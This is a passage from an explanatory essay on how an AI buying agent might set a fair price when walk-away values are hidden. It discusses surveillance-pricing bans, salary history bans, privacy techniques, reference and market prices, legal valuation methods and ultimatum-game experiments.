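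A shop would post the same notice whether it used the data to split the gain equally or to take all of it. Lawmakers have since moved from disclosure rules to bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 bills in 2026 and describes the three state laws that had passed by August. New York City's council followed in November.

| Place | Main restriction | Takes effect |
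|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Larger food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a shopper more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not set customised prices from personal data; other businesses must disclose when such data raised a price | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Nobody may use personal data and an algorithm to vary grocery prices, up or down | August 2027 |
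| New York City | Businesses may not use personal data and an algorithm to charge customers different prices | One year after the mayor signs |

California's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing by retailers at the end of August and sent it to the governor, according to KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026). New York's legislature passed a statewide ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones. The governor had not signed it as of late November, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

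Nearly all these bans allow discounts on terms that are public and the same for everyone eligible. They mostly prohibit the estimate itself, whatever the business does with it. Yet an equal-gains split requires different prices for different people. The seller of the sewing pattern would have to charge $45 to a visitor who would pay $90 and $20 to one who would pay $40. Connecticut's law covers digital goods, so it would generally stop her from setting those prices by inferring each visitor's limit from browsing data, even though she would take only half of the surplus from each sale. Maryland's narrower law would allow a business to use the same method to lower a price. WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs the Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) quotes New Jersey's attorney general as saying, when the governor signed that state's ban, that grocery prices should depend on the cost of a product,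 a view that makes the customer's walk-away value irrelevant to a fair price.

The New York State bill would also restrict the updating step. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) cites a memo from the attorney general's office saying that shops could still send coupons for things a family often buys, but could not offer a discount to a customer who had put an item in the cart and then hesitated. This hesitation corresponds to refusing $50, and the discount corresponds to the shop's revised offer.

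Retailers object that the bans will end discounts. They have an interest in saying so, but the ZipRecruiter results give the objection some support, since most customers there did better under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price. A ban protects customers willing to pay more from being charged more, but it can raise the price for others. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on who is willing to pay more, which may include both wealthy people and people with a sick child and no other pharmacy nearby.

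New Jersey lets shoppers sue, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate a shopper's loss. A shopper who paid $6 for something most people bought for $5 could claim $1. Compared with what she would have paid under an equal split, she might have lost more than that, or nothing, and a court could not tell which without knowing her walk-away value.

New York City goes further than a notice by giving customers the right to ask which personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how. If the business answers truthfully, customers could learn both that it estimated their walk-away value and how it used the estimate. But lawmakers wrote all of these rules for businesses that sell to consumers, so they probably don't cover an agent that buys a used bicycle from a private seller.

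### The case of previous pay

Employers used to estimate walk-away values by asking applicants what they earned in their last job. People who have a job rarely leave it for one that pays less, so previous pay is a good guide to the least an applicant would accept. Many American states and cities now forbid employers from asking.

Suppose two people could each do a job worth $100,000 a year to the employer, and one now earns $60,000 and the other $70,000. Splitting the gain equally pays them $80,000 and $85,000. If the first person was underpaid because of discrimination, half of the shortfall carries over to her new job, even if the new employer doesn't discriminate. A quarter carries over to the job after that if the next employer splits the gain the same way and values both workers equally.

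Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, found that women's earnings relative to men's rose by about 1 percent in states with salary history bans. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2020), in *Perpetuating Inequality*, looked only at people who changed jobs and found that pay rose by about 5 percent overall, 8 percent for women and 13 percent for African Americans. The two results are compatible because the bans affect only new hires, and few workers change jobs in any given year. Both studies cover only the first years of the bans, so the larger figures deserve some caution until longer data confirm them.

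Applicants can still volunteer their pay when employers are banned from asking about it. In a survey of American workers by Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2020), *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?*, 25 percent said they would disclose their pay without being asked, 17 percent would never disclose it, and the rest would do so only if asked. If those who volunteer are mostly well paid, an employer can treat silence as a sign of low pay. The same unravelling that occurs among sellers with written offers would then undo part of the ban's protection.

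### Hiding one record from the system

A platform that learns prices in the ordinary way can expose the people whose data it uses, though it could try to avoid this. Suppose $40 and $60 tie as the best price for a bicycle when the records of one buyer and seller are left out. That pair would trade at $60 but not at $40, so including their records leads the platform to post $60. Anyone who knows the other records can then deduce that the seller would have refused $40.

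*Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard remedy, differential privacy. The platform randomizes its choice so that no single record has much influence. Formally, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.105.

One way to achieve this is to draw the price at random and give prices with better records exponentially better odds. In the example, the two tied prices would each have a 50 percent chance. At ε = 0.1, the extra pair raises the chance of $60 to about 52.5 percent at most, so an observer who sees $60 learns almost nothing about the seller. She also has less reason to mislead the platform, because her record can hardly change the price.

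This doesn't work for every population. The only good price may lie in a gap between sellers' and buyers' values so narrow that any list of candidate prices drawn up in advance could miss it. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that no private method can always find such a price. If the values are smooth, meaning that they don't bunch too tightly around particular values, privacy requires relatively few extra records. To come within α of the greatest possible total gain, where 1 is the largest possible value, the platform needs on the order of 1/α² + 1/(εα) records. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 records for accuracy and another 1,000 for privacy, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. But real walk-away values probably bunch at round numbers, and the values in the bicycle example, where only $20 and $40 are possible, aren't smooth at all.

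A more basic limit is that differential privacy protects the sellers in the records, and the seller now talking to the agent may not be one of them. If the records show that people who must sell by Saturday usually take $20, the agent can use that estimate to offer her $21, even if the records include none of her own sales and the method perfectly protects the privacy of everyone in them.

### Computing the midpoint in secret

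Two bargainers can use a cryptographic tool called secure two-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a result from private inputs so that each side learns only the result and whatever follows from it. It is the general solution to a problem Andrew Yao posed in 1982, when he asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either revealing his wealth.

In one version, the agent's computer breaks the calculation into simple logical steps and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random key. It locks each possible result of a step so that only the matching pair of keys opens it. The seller's computer receives the locked results and the keys for the agent's figure. It collects the keys for the seller's own figure by a method that hides from the agent which ones it took. At each step it can open only one result, which is a key for the next step. The last step gives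 it the price without showing it the agent's figure or any of the numbers in between.

With an equal split, the cryptography keeps the seller's figure secret only during the calculation. Afterwards, the principal knows both the price, p, and his own limit, b. Since p is the midpoint between the two figures, he can calculate hers as 2p − b. If the price is $60 and his limit is $100, her figure is $20. The secrecy is still useful because, if both sides are bound by the price, he learns her figure too late to exploit it in this deal. If no deal is possible, he learns only that she needs more than he would pay.

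Rounding the price would hide a little more but make the split less equal. If the computation rounds to the nearest $10, a price of $60 shows only that her figure is between $10 and $30. The rounded price can be up to $5 away from the midpoint, which changes her share of an $80 surplus by up to about 6 percentage points.

The two sides must also run the computation only once. Even if it reports only whether a deal is possible, an agent that can repeat it with different limits can work out the other side's walk-away value. By halving the range each time, the agent can find a value between $0 and $100 to the nearest dollar in seven runs.

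The protocol is essentially the sealed-offer game with stronger secrecy, and it doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. The parties have the same reasons to misstate their figures as they do in the original game.

### Who bears the errors?

An agent will usually have better data on some groups than on others. It may have thousands of records from people who sell online every month and hardly any from older people or recent immigrants. It may also misread their tone, taking a blunt "no" from someone writing in a second language as a sign of a high walk-away value, or an apologetic "no" as a sign of a low one.

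If the agent systematically underestimates a group's walk-away values by $20, each member who sells gets $10 less than she would from an equal split. Errors that cancel out on average can also do harm. Suppose every member of the group needs at least $40, and the agent is equally likely to guess $20 or $60. If the principal would pay up to $100, the agent offers $60 or $80, which averages to the correct $70. If the principal would pay only up to $50, a guess of $20 leads to an offer of $35, which the seller refuses, and a guess of $60 leads the agent to conclude that no deal is possible. The seller never makes a sale, though she would get $45 each time if the agent guessed correctly.

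Better estimates help a group only if the agent uses them to share the gain. If the agent is exploitative, the group it estimates less accurately can do better. Suppose it knows every seller's walk-away value in one group but only the even odds in another. Sellers who need $20 then gain $1 in the first group and $21 in the second. Collecting more data on the second group, the usual remedy for unequal accuracy, would cost those sellers $20.

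Some of the new pricing laws address groups directly. Maryland's law forbids covered businesses from using data on legally protected characteristics when this denies a shopper an advantage that others get. New York City allows discounts for groups such as veterans or teachers if customers say they belong to them, but not if the business infers it. Neither rule would apply to an agent that never records a seller's group but makes larger errors when estimating the walk-away values of that group's members.

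The agent may also fail to notice that it has been underpaying a group of sellers, because completed deals don't reveal the least those sellers would have accepted. Refusals are more informative, but an agent that treats its first offer as final never finds out how much too low that offer was.

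## Can a market or reference price stand in for the walk-away value?

If an agent can't trust the walk-away value a seller reports and doesn't want to estimate it, the agent can use a reference price instead, such as the going rate. If similar bicycles usually sell for $65, it pays $65 to any seller who accepts. Like any posted price, this gives the seller no reason to lie about her walk-away value. But the going rate depends on what other buyers and sellers want, so the agent needs a separate argument that it is fair to this buyer and seller.

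### What competition would have charged

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) asks how a deal can be unfair to someone who gains from it. After a blizzard, a hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer who now values a shovel at more than $30 buys one and is better off. If the store has exploited her, she must have paid more than some fair price, and Wertheimer needs to say what that price is.

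He considers comparing the two sides' gains and rejects the idea. In the 2005 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Exploitation*, he points out that the customer may well gain more from the shovel than the store gains from her money. A surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation also gains less than the patient. A party with little to gain can easily walk away, which is the source of its power over the other party.

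The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) gives figures for a similar case. A hiker lost in the desert values his life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water worth almost nothing to the seller. The hiker gets 99.9 percent of the surplus, so splitting the gains equally would raise the price to about $500,000. Measuring the gains in welfare instead of dollars doesn't help, because staying alive matters far more to the hiker than $1,000 does to the seller. This is a serious objection to equal gains as a general theory of fair prices. It has less force for a used bicycle, where neither side is desperate and a price of $60 doesn't look like extortion.

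Wertheimer proposes comparing what each side gains with what it would have gained in a hypothetical competitive market, where people are well informed and nobody can dictate terms. *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard, 2021) explains the idea with one of Wertheimer's examples. Joe is stranded in a snowstorm and would pay up to 100 denarii for a rescue. Jane would do it for 50 but wants to charge him 100. Then Ann, who would also do it for 50, arrives. If the two women can't collude, they undercut each other until the price reaches 50. Wertheimer considers that the fair price even if Ann never turns up.

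At 50 denarii, Joe keeps the whole surplus, whereas under an equal split he would pay 75. So Wertheimer's standard isn't an approximation of an equal split. An agent that pays the market price because it doesn't know the midpoint between the two walk-away values is using Wertheimer's price for a different purpose from his.

The idea is much older than Wertheimer. Thomas Aquinas seems to have regarded the just price of a thing as its prevailing market price, according to the encyclopedia's current version, and John Locke said so explicitly. On this view, a seller can profit from general scarcity but not from one buyer's distress. Locke allowed a merchant to charge more for corn in a town near famine than in a town with normal supplies, because everybody in the first town faces the higher price. But if anchors usually cost £100, a captain with a spare may not charge £5,000 to a ship that has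 lost all its anchors.

Wertheimer claimed only that a competitive price may well be non-exploitative, whether or not it is just all things considered. In a discussion of medical research in poor countries, *'Relief of oppression'* quotes his admission that a standard for fair transactions is "notoriously difficult to specify".

### Whose market, and how just?

The hypothetical market has no definite price until someone specifies who is in it. With two rescuers and one stranded motorist, the price is 50 denarii. If there is one rescuer and two motorists who would each pay 100, the motorists outbid each other and the price is 100. For snow shovels, we naturally imagine the usual number of shops and customers, which gives the usual price of $15. But there is no usual number of rescuers on an empty road in a snowstorm, and the number of rescuers and motorists we assume determines who gets the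 surplus.

The encyclopedia's current version also questions Wertheimer's two conditions, full information and no undue pressure. Information is costly to acquire, and universities charge for it without necessarily cheating anyone. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, which isn't unfair. It seems different if a thief took her lunch or she is starving. One can repair the conditions by excluding only unjust advantages and pressures, but then the fair price is the price in a just market, and one needs a theory of justice to find it.

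A competitive price can also be low because one side starts with very little. If many people have no land, savings or other employers, competition among them for jobs can produce a very low wage. Richard reads Wertheimer as tying fairness to Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and argues against this link. He says a fairer wage may be possible even when a labour market is in equilibrium, but high transaction costs keep the market from reaching it. He concludes that efficiency is irrelevant to whether a wage is exploitative.

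Lawmakers often act on a similar doubt. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on paying people to take part in trials that deliberately infect them, notes that many societies set minimum wages regardless of what the market price would be, because most workers have weak bargaining power. The doubt matters more for wages than for the bicycle, since few people live on what they get for a used bicycle. But showing that someone got the market price can't settle a dispute about fairness if the complaint is about the market itself.

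### Should a worse alternative mean a worse price?

A separate moral argument for a reference price doesn't depend on competition being fair. Suppose a seller would accept $20 instead of $40 only because she needs cash today. An agent that splits the gain equally then pays her $10 less because she is short of money.

John Rawls made this objection to the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who in 1955 used bargaining theory to divide playing time between two musicians in neighbouring flats. Braithwaite gave the trumpeter more evenings than the pianist because the trumpeter minded less if both played at once, and so had less to lose if they failed to agree. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls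 adds wealth, political power and native endowments to the advantages that should not shape a fair agreement. Fisher and McClennen argue that Rawls's principle for judging inequalities requires a model of bargaining that excludes threat advantage.

Rawls was writing about principles for a whole society and didn't claim that the parties to a private sale must always ignore what they could do elsewhere. The objection still has some force for a single sale, particularly when the weaker side's position results from an injustice. The encyclopedia describes a traveller who has to sell her phone because someone burgled her hotel room. Given time, she might get as much as $1,000 for it. Today her walk-away value is $100, and the only buyer she can find would pay at most $200. Nash's solution gives a price of $150, which is lower than it would have been without the burglary.

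But replacing her walk-away value with the market price could make things worse for her. If the buyer must pay $1,000 or nothing, he won't buy, and she will have no money for the night. A walk-away value reflects bargaining power, but it also measures what a person gives up by trading, and the two sides' values together determine whether a deal is worth making. Rawls's objection is a reason to keep bad alternatives from reducing someone's share of the gain, but it doesn't justify preventing the gain.

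Philosophers call a more general version of this reply the nonworseness problem. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* uses it to question whether many supposedly exploitative deals are wrong. If the buyer may permissibly leave the traveller with no deal, it is hard to see how he can wrong her by offering one she prefers and freely accepts. Richard credits David Faraci with one answer, that a deal can be unfair even though outsiders shouldn't block it. Wertheimer adds that banning bad terms sometimes produces better ones, since a monopolist that may not charge an exorbitant price may prefer a reasonable price to no sale.

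That answer works only when the stronger side could afford the better terms. Suppose the agent may buy a bicycle only at exactly $65. If its principal would pay up to $100, the restriction protects a seller who would have accepted $21. If its principal would pay no more than $50, the restriction prevents a deal that would have benefited both the principal and the seller. Only the agent knows which case applies, and if the rule made an exception for principals who can't afford $65, every agent would claim to work for one.

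Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, try to protect the weaker party without blocking deals. They propose that when one side is in dire need and the other has a vastly better alternative, the stronger side should negotiate as if the weaker one had a better alternative than she really has. This imaginary alternative should be good enough to remove the extreme imbalance, but not so good that no gain is left. If a seller is desperate and the principal would pay at most $50, the agent could treat her as if she had another offer of up to $50.

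Their rule solves the traveller's problem, but to apply it, the stronger side must know how bad the weaker side's real alternative is. A reference price is supposed to make that private information unnecessary.

### Three sellers and a price of $65

The principal would again pay up to $100, and the agent offers every seller $65. One seller would accept as little as $20 and another $40. The third rides the bicycle to work and won't sell it for less than $70.

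| Seller's walk-away value | Midpoint | Result | Seller's gain | Principal's gain | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | Sale at $65 | $45 | $35 | 56% |
| $40 | $70 | Sale at $65 | $25 | $35 | 42% |
| $70 | $85 | No sale | $0 | $0 | None |

For the sellers at $20 and $40, the market price of $65 is $5 from the midpoint, so each gets close to half the gain. The seller at $70 refuses, though she and the principal could each have gained $15 at $85. The market price comes close for the first two sellers only because it happens to be near the midpoint between the principal's limit and theirs. With the principal's limit at $100, it would split the gain equally with a seller whose limit is $30.

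With a different principal, the same $65 price can give a very different result. If the bicycle is the model his father rode and he would pay $200, the midpoint between his limit and the seller's $20 is $110, and at $65 she gets a quarter of the surplus. If he would pay only $68, the midpoint is $44, and at $65 she gets about 94 percent. If he would pay only $60, he won't buy at $65, and a deal worth $40 is lost. The agent knows its principal's limit, so it can sometimes tell that the going rate must be unfair. When the limit is $200, for example, any seller who accepts $65 gets less than half the surplus, whatever her walk-away value is.

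The agent could try to recover the blocked deals by paying $65 where possible, and otherwise the nearest price that both sides accept. The seller who needs $70 would then sell for $70. But a seller who needs $20 could claim to need $90, so the agent would again be relying on reports.

### When it is easy to go elsewhere

The blocked sale in the table assumes that the principal can't get a similar bicycle from anyone else. If plenty of them are on sale at $65, he has no reason to pay this seller $85, and his walk-away value isn't really $100. It is $65 plus whatever it costs him in time and trouble to find another. In the same way, a seller who could easily find another buyer won't accept much less than $65, even if the bicycle is worth only $20 to her in the shed. (This treats a sale elsewhere as part of the walk-away value, which is one of the two readings of an outside offer.)

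Suppose the market price is $65 and going elsewhere would cost each side $4. The principal will pay at most $69 and the seller will accept no less than $61, so any deal they make will be within $4 of the $65 midpoint. In a thick market, meaning one with many buyers and sellers of similar goods, the reference price is a good proxy for the midpoint. It is also least needed there, because little surplus is left to divide. Most of the gain from trading comes from the existence of the market, and neither side could have taken much of it from the other.

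The shares can still be unequal. If finding another bicycle would cost the principal $10 and finding another buyer would cost the seller $2, their walk-away values are $75 and $63, and the midpoint is $69. At the market price of $65, the principal gains $10 and the seller $2. In general, each side gains the cost it avoids by not going elsewhere, and the price is off the midpoint by half the difference between the two costs. The side with the worse alternative therefore gains more, whereas Rawls feared that bargaining would do the opposite.

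This gives a rough test of when to use a reference price. If both sides could replace each other within a day, an error in the price can't matter much. As replacement becomes harder, there is more money to divide, and the going rate becomes a worse guide to dividing it.

### The price people are used to

Ordinary judgements of fairness often start from a reference price too, though not necessarily a competitive one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, telephoned random samples of residents in Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various business decisions were acceptable or unfair. About 100 to 160 people answered each of these questions:

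| Decision | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm | 82% |
| A profitable copy shop cuts its employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others now work for $7 | 83% |
| The same shop hires a replacement at $7 after the employee leaves | 27% |
| A grocer whose lettuce cost 30 cents more than usual charges 30 cents more for it | 21% |
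| A landlord adds $40 to a planned rent because the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move | 91% |
| A manager asks four qualified applicants for the lowest salary they would accept and hires the cheapest | 64% |

Kahneman and his colleagues explain the answers with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, usually the last price they paid or the prevailing one, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may pass on higher costs, but it may not raise prices merely because people need the product more. It also doesn't have to share the gain when its costs fall. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table, 53 percent of respondents found it acceptable for the factory to keep the whole saving.

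These answers conflict with an equal-gains split. Suppose a customer values a shovel at $20 on an ordinary day and the store would accept as little as $10, so the equal-gains price is $15. If the storm raises the customer's value to $40, the equal-gains price rises to $25. Most respondents objected to a price of $20. They seem to think the store should get none of the extra surplus the storm creates.

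Large majorities condemned both the landlord, who infers his tenant's walk-away value, and the manager, who asks the applicants for theirs directly. The answers suggest that people would start out suspicious of an agent that used the same information to split the gain. But they don't establish this, because in both cases the stronger side used the information for its own profit.

Later work has found similar attitudes elsewhere. When Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York in 1990 whether flower sellers could fairly raise their prices on a holiday, about two thirds in each city said no. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) used experiments to test where such views come from. Buyers used to high market prices were more likely to regard high prices as fair, and employees used to high wages were more likely to see low wages as unfair.

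That last finding is a problem for treating a reference price as evidence of what is just. Kahneman and colleagues had already warned that a reference transaction guides people's judgements "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and that terms that at first seem unfair can become the reference in time. They describe their rules as a summary of public opinion and don't defend them as morally correct.

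People can also disagree about which price is the reference. During a shortage of a popular car, 71 percent of survey respondents called it unfair for a dealer to start charging $200 above the list price. Only 42 percent called it unfair for a dealer who had been selling at $200 below list to withdraw the discount, though the price rose by $200 in both cases. If a used bicycle sells for $65, both sides could honestly feel cheated, the seller because she paid more for it and the buyer because he has seen a similar one for $50.

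### How courts construct a price

Courts and tax authorities often have to set a price for a sale that never happened, and they have developed methods for doing so. American tax rules define fair market value as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither were under compulsion and both had reasonable knowledge of the facts. Wertheimer chose nearly the same two conditions.

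An appraiser usually finds the figure by taking recent sale prices of similar property and adjusting them for differences. Suppose three bicycles like this one sold last month for $73, $60 and $65. The first had new tyres worth $8, and the second had a worn chain that costs $5 to replace, so the appraiser adjusts both prices to $65. This method doesn't take into account what this seller would accept, but the result does depend on the bargaining strength of the buyers and sellers in the sample. If people who sell bicycles are usually in a hurry and buyers aren't, comparable sales will give a price that favours buyers, and the appraiser will report it as neutral.

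Patent law relies more on facts about the parties themselves. When a company has used a patented invention without permission, an American court can award the royalty the two sides would have agreed to in a hypothetical negotiation just before the infringement began. *Georgia-Pacific v. United States Plywood* (1970) lists fifteen factors for estimating that royalty, including the royalties the patent's owner has accepted from others, the rates users pay for comparable patents, the product's profitability, and the invention's advantages over older methods.

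Some of these factors are evidence of walk-away values. If the infringer expected to earn $10 a unit with the invention and $6 with the best alternative design, it would have paid up to $4 a unit. If the owner would have licensed the patent for $1 a unit, the royalty must lie between $1 and $4. Unlike an agent buying a bicycle, the court can order both companies to hand over their internal forecasts and punish them for lying.

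American courts won't simply take the midpoint. In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), an expert witness started from an equal split of the extra profit, based on Nash's bargaining solution, then adjusted it to give the patent's owner 45 percent and Apple 55 percent. The appeals court rejected the method because the expert hadn't shown that the premises of Nash's theorem fitted the case. An agent that announces a midpoint as the fair price is open to the same criticism, and it has far less evidence about the other side than the expert had.

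The older doctrine of *laesio enormis*, or "enormous loss", uses a reference price only to set a limit. A Roman seller of land who received less than half of the just price could undo the sale unless the buyer paid the difference. Medieval jurists extended the protection to buyers, and Austria's civil code still contains a version of it, though not for people who knew the true value when they agreed.

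With a market price of $65, the half-price test would let the seller undo a sale below $32.50 and the buyer undo one above $130. It therefore catches an offer of $21 to a seller who needs only $20. It doesn't help a seller who needs $40 and gets $41, because $41 is well above half the market price, even though she gains only $1 of a $60 surplus. The test is easy to apply because it ignores the surplus, but this also means that it can only rule out extreme prices and can't show that a price which passes is fair. It still seems sensible as a safeguard against gross exploitation.

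### Goods with no going rate

All of these methods need similar sales, and some things have none. If a local craftsman built the frame of the seller's bicycle for her grandfather, the appraiser can look at other handmade frames, but the adjustments soon become larger than the prices they adjust. The hypothetical market doesn't give a single price either, because the price of a unique thing depends on who happens to want it. If two collectors who would pay $900 and $700 bid against each other, the price ends up at about $700. With only the first collector, it could be anything from the seller's minimum to $900. Finding the price therefore requires knowing the buyers' and seller's private values.

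Kahneman and colleagues noticed that people don't mind someone selling a house or a painting for as much as it will fetch. They suggest this is because the buyer could resell it, so a high price doesn't feel like a loss. This explains why auctions of such things cause little resentment, but it doesn't help two people bargaining when there is no other bidder.

*Ethics of Buying DNA* applies Wertheimer's standard to companies that might pay customers for their genetic data. One possible baseline it uses is the price that two well-informed parties would agree on in a competitive market. When there are few past sales to consult, that price is an estimate, and the company will usually have better information for making it than the customer.

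Even for company shares, which are much easier to compare, courts have had difficulty both defining and measuring the "fair value" that shareholders who oppose a merger can often demand in cash (Campbell 1999, *Fair Value and Fair Price in Corporate Acquisitions*). One reason not to rely on the stock price is that the buyer may have influenced it. *The Shareholders' Appraisal Remedy and How Courts Determine Fair Value* (Wertheimer 1998) describes how majority shareholders can temporarily depress a company's share price and then buy out the minority cheaply.

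### When someone has moved the reference price

A used-bicycle price is easier to manipulate than a share price because it is based on fewer sales. Suppose an agent averages the last six sales, of which five were at $65 and one was a sham sale at $95 that the seller arranged with a friend. The sham sale raises the average to $70. The agent can protect itself from one false record by using the median, which stays at $65, but four such records out of six would raise the median to $95. Once agents rely on a published figure, buyers and sellers have a reason to influence it, just as they had a reason to misstate their own values before.

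A reference price can also move without any false records if competitors let the same software set their prices. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that its recommendations helped them avoid competing on price. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and let it train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement.

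Suppose software of this kind raises every rent in a district from $2,000 to $2,100. A tenant's agent that compares a new lease with others nearby will find that $2,100 is normal. The comparable leases are all genuine, but none shows what rents would have been if the landlords had competed. Averages and medians don't help, because every rent in the sample has risen. The agent would have to compare these rents with those in another district or an earlier year, and then separate the effect of the software from everything else that changes rents.

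Wertheimer's hypothetical market at least gives the tenant grounds for complaint, since landlords who coordinate their prices aren't competing. But someone must reconstruct the competitive rent to calculate how much she has overpaid, whereas the appeal of a reference price was that anyone could look it up. Tenants may also stop objecting to the higher rents if they last several years, just as the buyers in Herz and Taubinsky's experiments got used to high prices.

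## Do people divide fairly when they cannot see each other's values?

In the telephone surveys, people judged other people's deals and had no money at stake. Experimenters have also given people real money to divide, usually in the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any positive amount and proposers would offer next to nothing. But proposers often offer close to half, and responders turn down some of the smaller offers.

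In the usual version of the game, both players can see the sum, so the responder knows exactly how unfair an offer is. A bicycle seller who faces a skilled agent doesn't know what the agent's principal would pay, so the result may not help the seller.

### Hiding one value, or both

Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, tested what happens when players can't see how much there is to divide. They recruited 374 people at the Wharton School and Stanford, and made half of them buyers and half sellers. The buyer's walk-away value was equally likely to be 70 or 90 units, and the seller's was equally likely to be 10 or 30. Everyone knew these values and odds. In each of 30 rounds, each buyer was paired with a random seller and named one price, which the seller could accept or refuse. The experimenters paid each player for one randomly selected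 round, at 50 cents a unit, so a pair had between $20 and $40 to divide.

Players always knew their own value. Depending on the session, the buyer, the seller, both or neither also learned the other's value. Everyone in a session knew who had which information. When both sides knew both values, the game was an ordinary ultimatum game presented as a sale.

The table shows results for the last ten rounds, by which time the players had experience. Shares are percentages of the available surplus, and a refused offer counts as zero for both sides. Inequality is the buyer's share minus the seller's, or zero if the seller got at least as much as the buyer.

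| Who knew the other side's value | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% | 10.2 points |
| Seller only | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% | 20.1 points |
| Buyer only | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% | 20.6 points |
| Neither | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% | 25.0 points |

Inequality rose from 10.22 to 24.98 percentage points, an increase of nearly 150 percent, when neither side knew the other's value. The change in a typical deal was less dramatic. Excluding refusals, sellers got about 44 percent of the surplus when both sides knew each other's values and about 37 percent when neither did. For a bicycle with an $80 surplus, the difference is about $6.

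Hiding the values had little effect on how many deals went through. Many worthwhile deals failed in the sealed-offer experiments, but pairs in those experiments often had little or nothing to gain. Here every pair had at least 40 units to share, and both players knew it.

### Posing as a poorer buyer

A seller's walk-away value is 10. An equal split would set the price at 50 with a buyer who values the item at 90, and at 40 with a buyer who values it at 70. If she can't see the buyer's value, the buyer at 90 can offer 40, which would be a fair offer from the buyer at 70. He then gains 50 units and she gains 30.

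Huang and colleagues found that when sellers couldn't see buyers' values, buyers with a value of 90 roughly imitated those with a value of 70, and the two groups made similar offers on average. Buyers at 90 offered about 6.8 units less than they did when the seller could see their value, if they knew the seller's value themselves. If they didn't know it, they offered about 4.5 units less. Buyers at 70 had no lower-value buyers to imitate, and their offers hardly changed.

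The buyers' low offers were deliberate. After the last round, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate guesses about which offers sellers had accepted. Their guesses showed that they expected an uninformed seller to treat a low offer as if it came from a buyer whose value was 70, whatever the buyer's actual value.

Buyers with a value of 90 also offered about 4 units less when they didn't know the seller's value, even when the seller knew theirs. They seem to have acted as if every seller's value were 10, the assumption that makes a low offer look most generous.

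### Giving the buyer the benefit of the doubt

Buyers would not have gained from lower offers if sellers had refused more of them. Refusals stayed roughly level, so sellers must have accepted worse terms. But when Huang and colleagues compared sellers who had the same value and faced the same offer, most differences between sessions were too small to be reliable. The evidence that offers fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that sellers became more willing to accept low ones.

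The one clear exception was among sellers with a value of 30 who couldn't see the buyer's value. They were about 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer couldn't see their value either. An offer of 40 leaves such a seller a gain of only 10 units. That looks like an insult from a buyer who knows the seller's value, but a buyer who doesn't may have meant to be fair to a seller with a value of 10.

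Kim, Moser and Kagel (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, also found that responders cared about the proposer's motives. The players bargained over chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Responders were significantly more likely to refuse an unequal division of the money if the proposer had made it on purpose than if he clearly hadn't.

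Sellers also judged buyers too charitably. Huang and colleagues paid them to estimate how likely it was that each offer had come from a buyer at 70. When neither side knew the other's value, sellers who received offers between 25 and 45 greatly overestimated this chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that people who dislike unfair treatment prefer to believe they haven't received it, so they can take the money without resentment. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and some sellers may not have realised how often richer buyers posed as poorer ones.

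### Did it hurt sellers to be known?

If buyers had been purely selfish, they would have offered barely more than the seller's value when they knew it. Sellers whose value was 10 should therefore have done better when buyers didn't know it.

Sellers received a larger share when buyers knew the sellers' values. When the seller couldn't see the buyer's value, her share was 34.5 percent if the buyer knew hers and 31.9 percent if he didn't. When she could see his, her share was 39.0 percent and 35.1 percent, respectively. Buyers never gained noticeably from learning the seller's value, and they earned less when they learned it if the seller already knew theirs.

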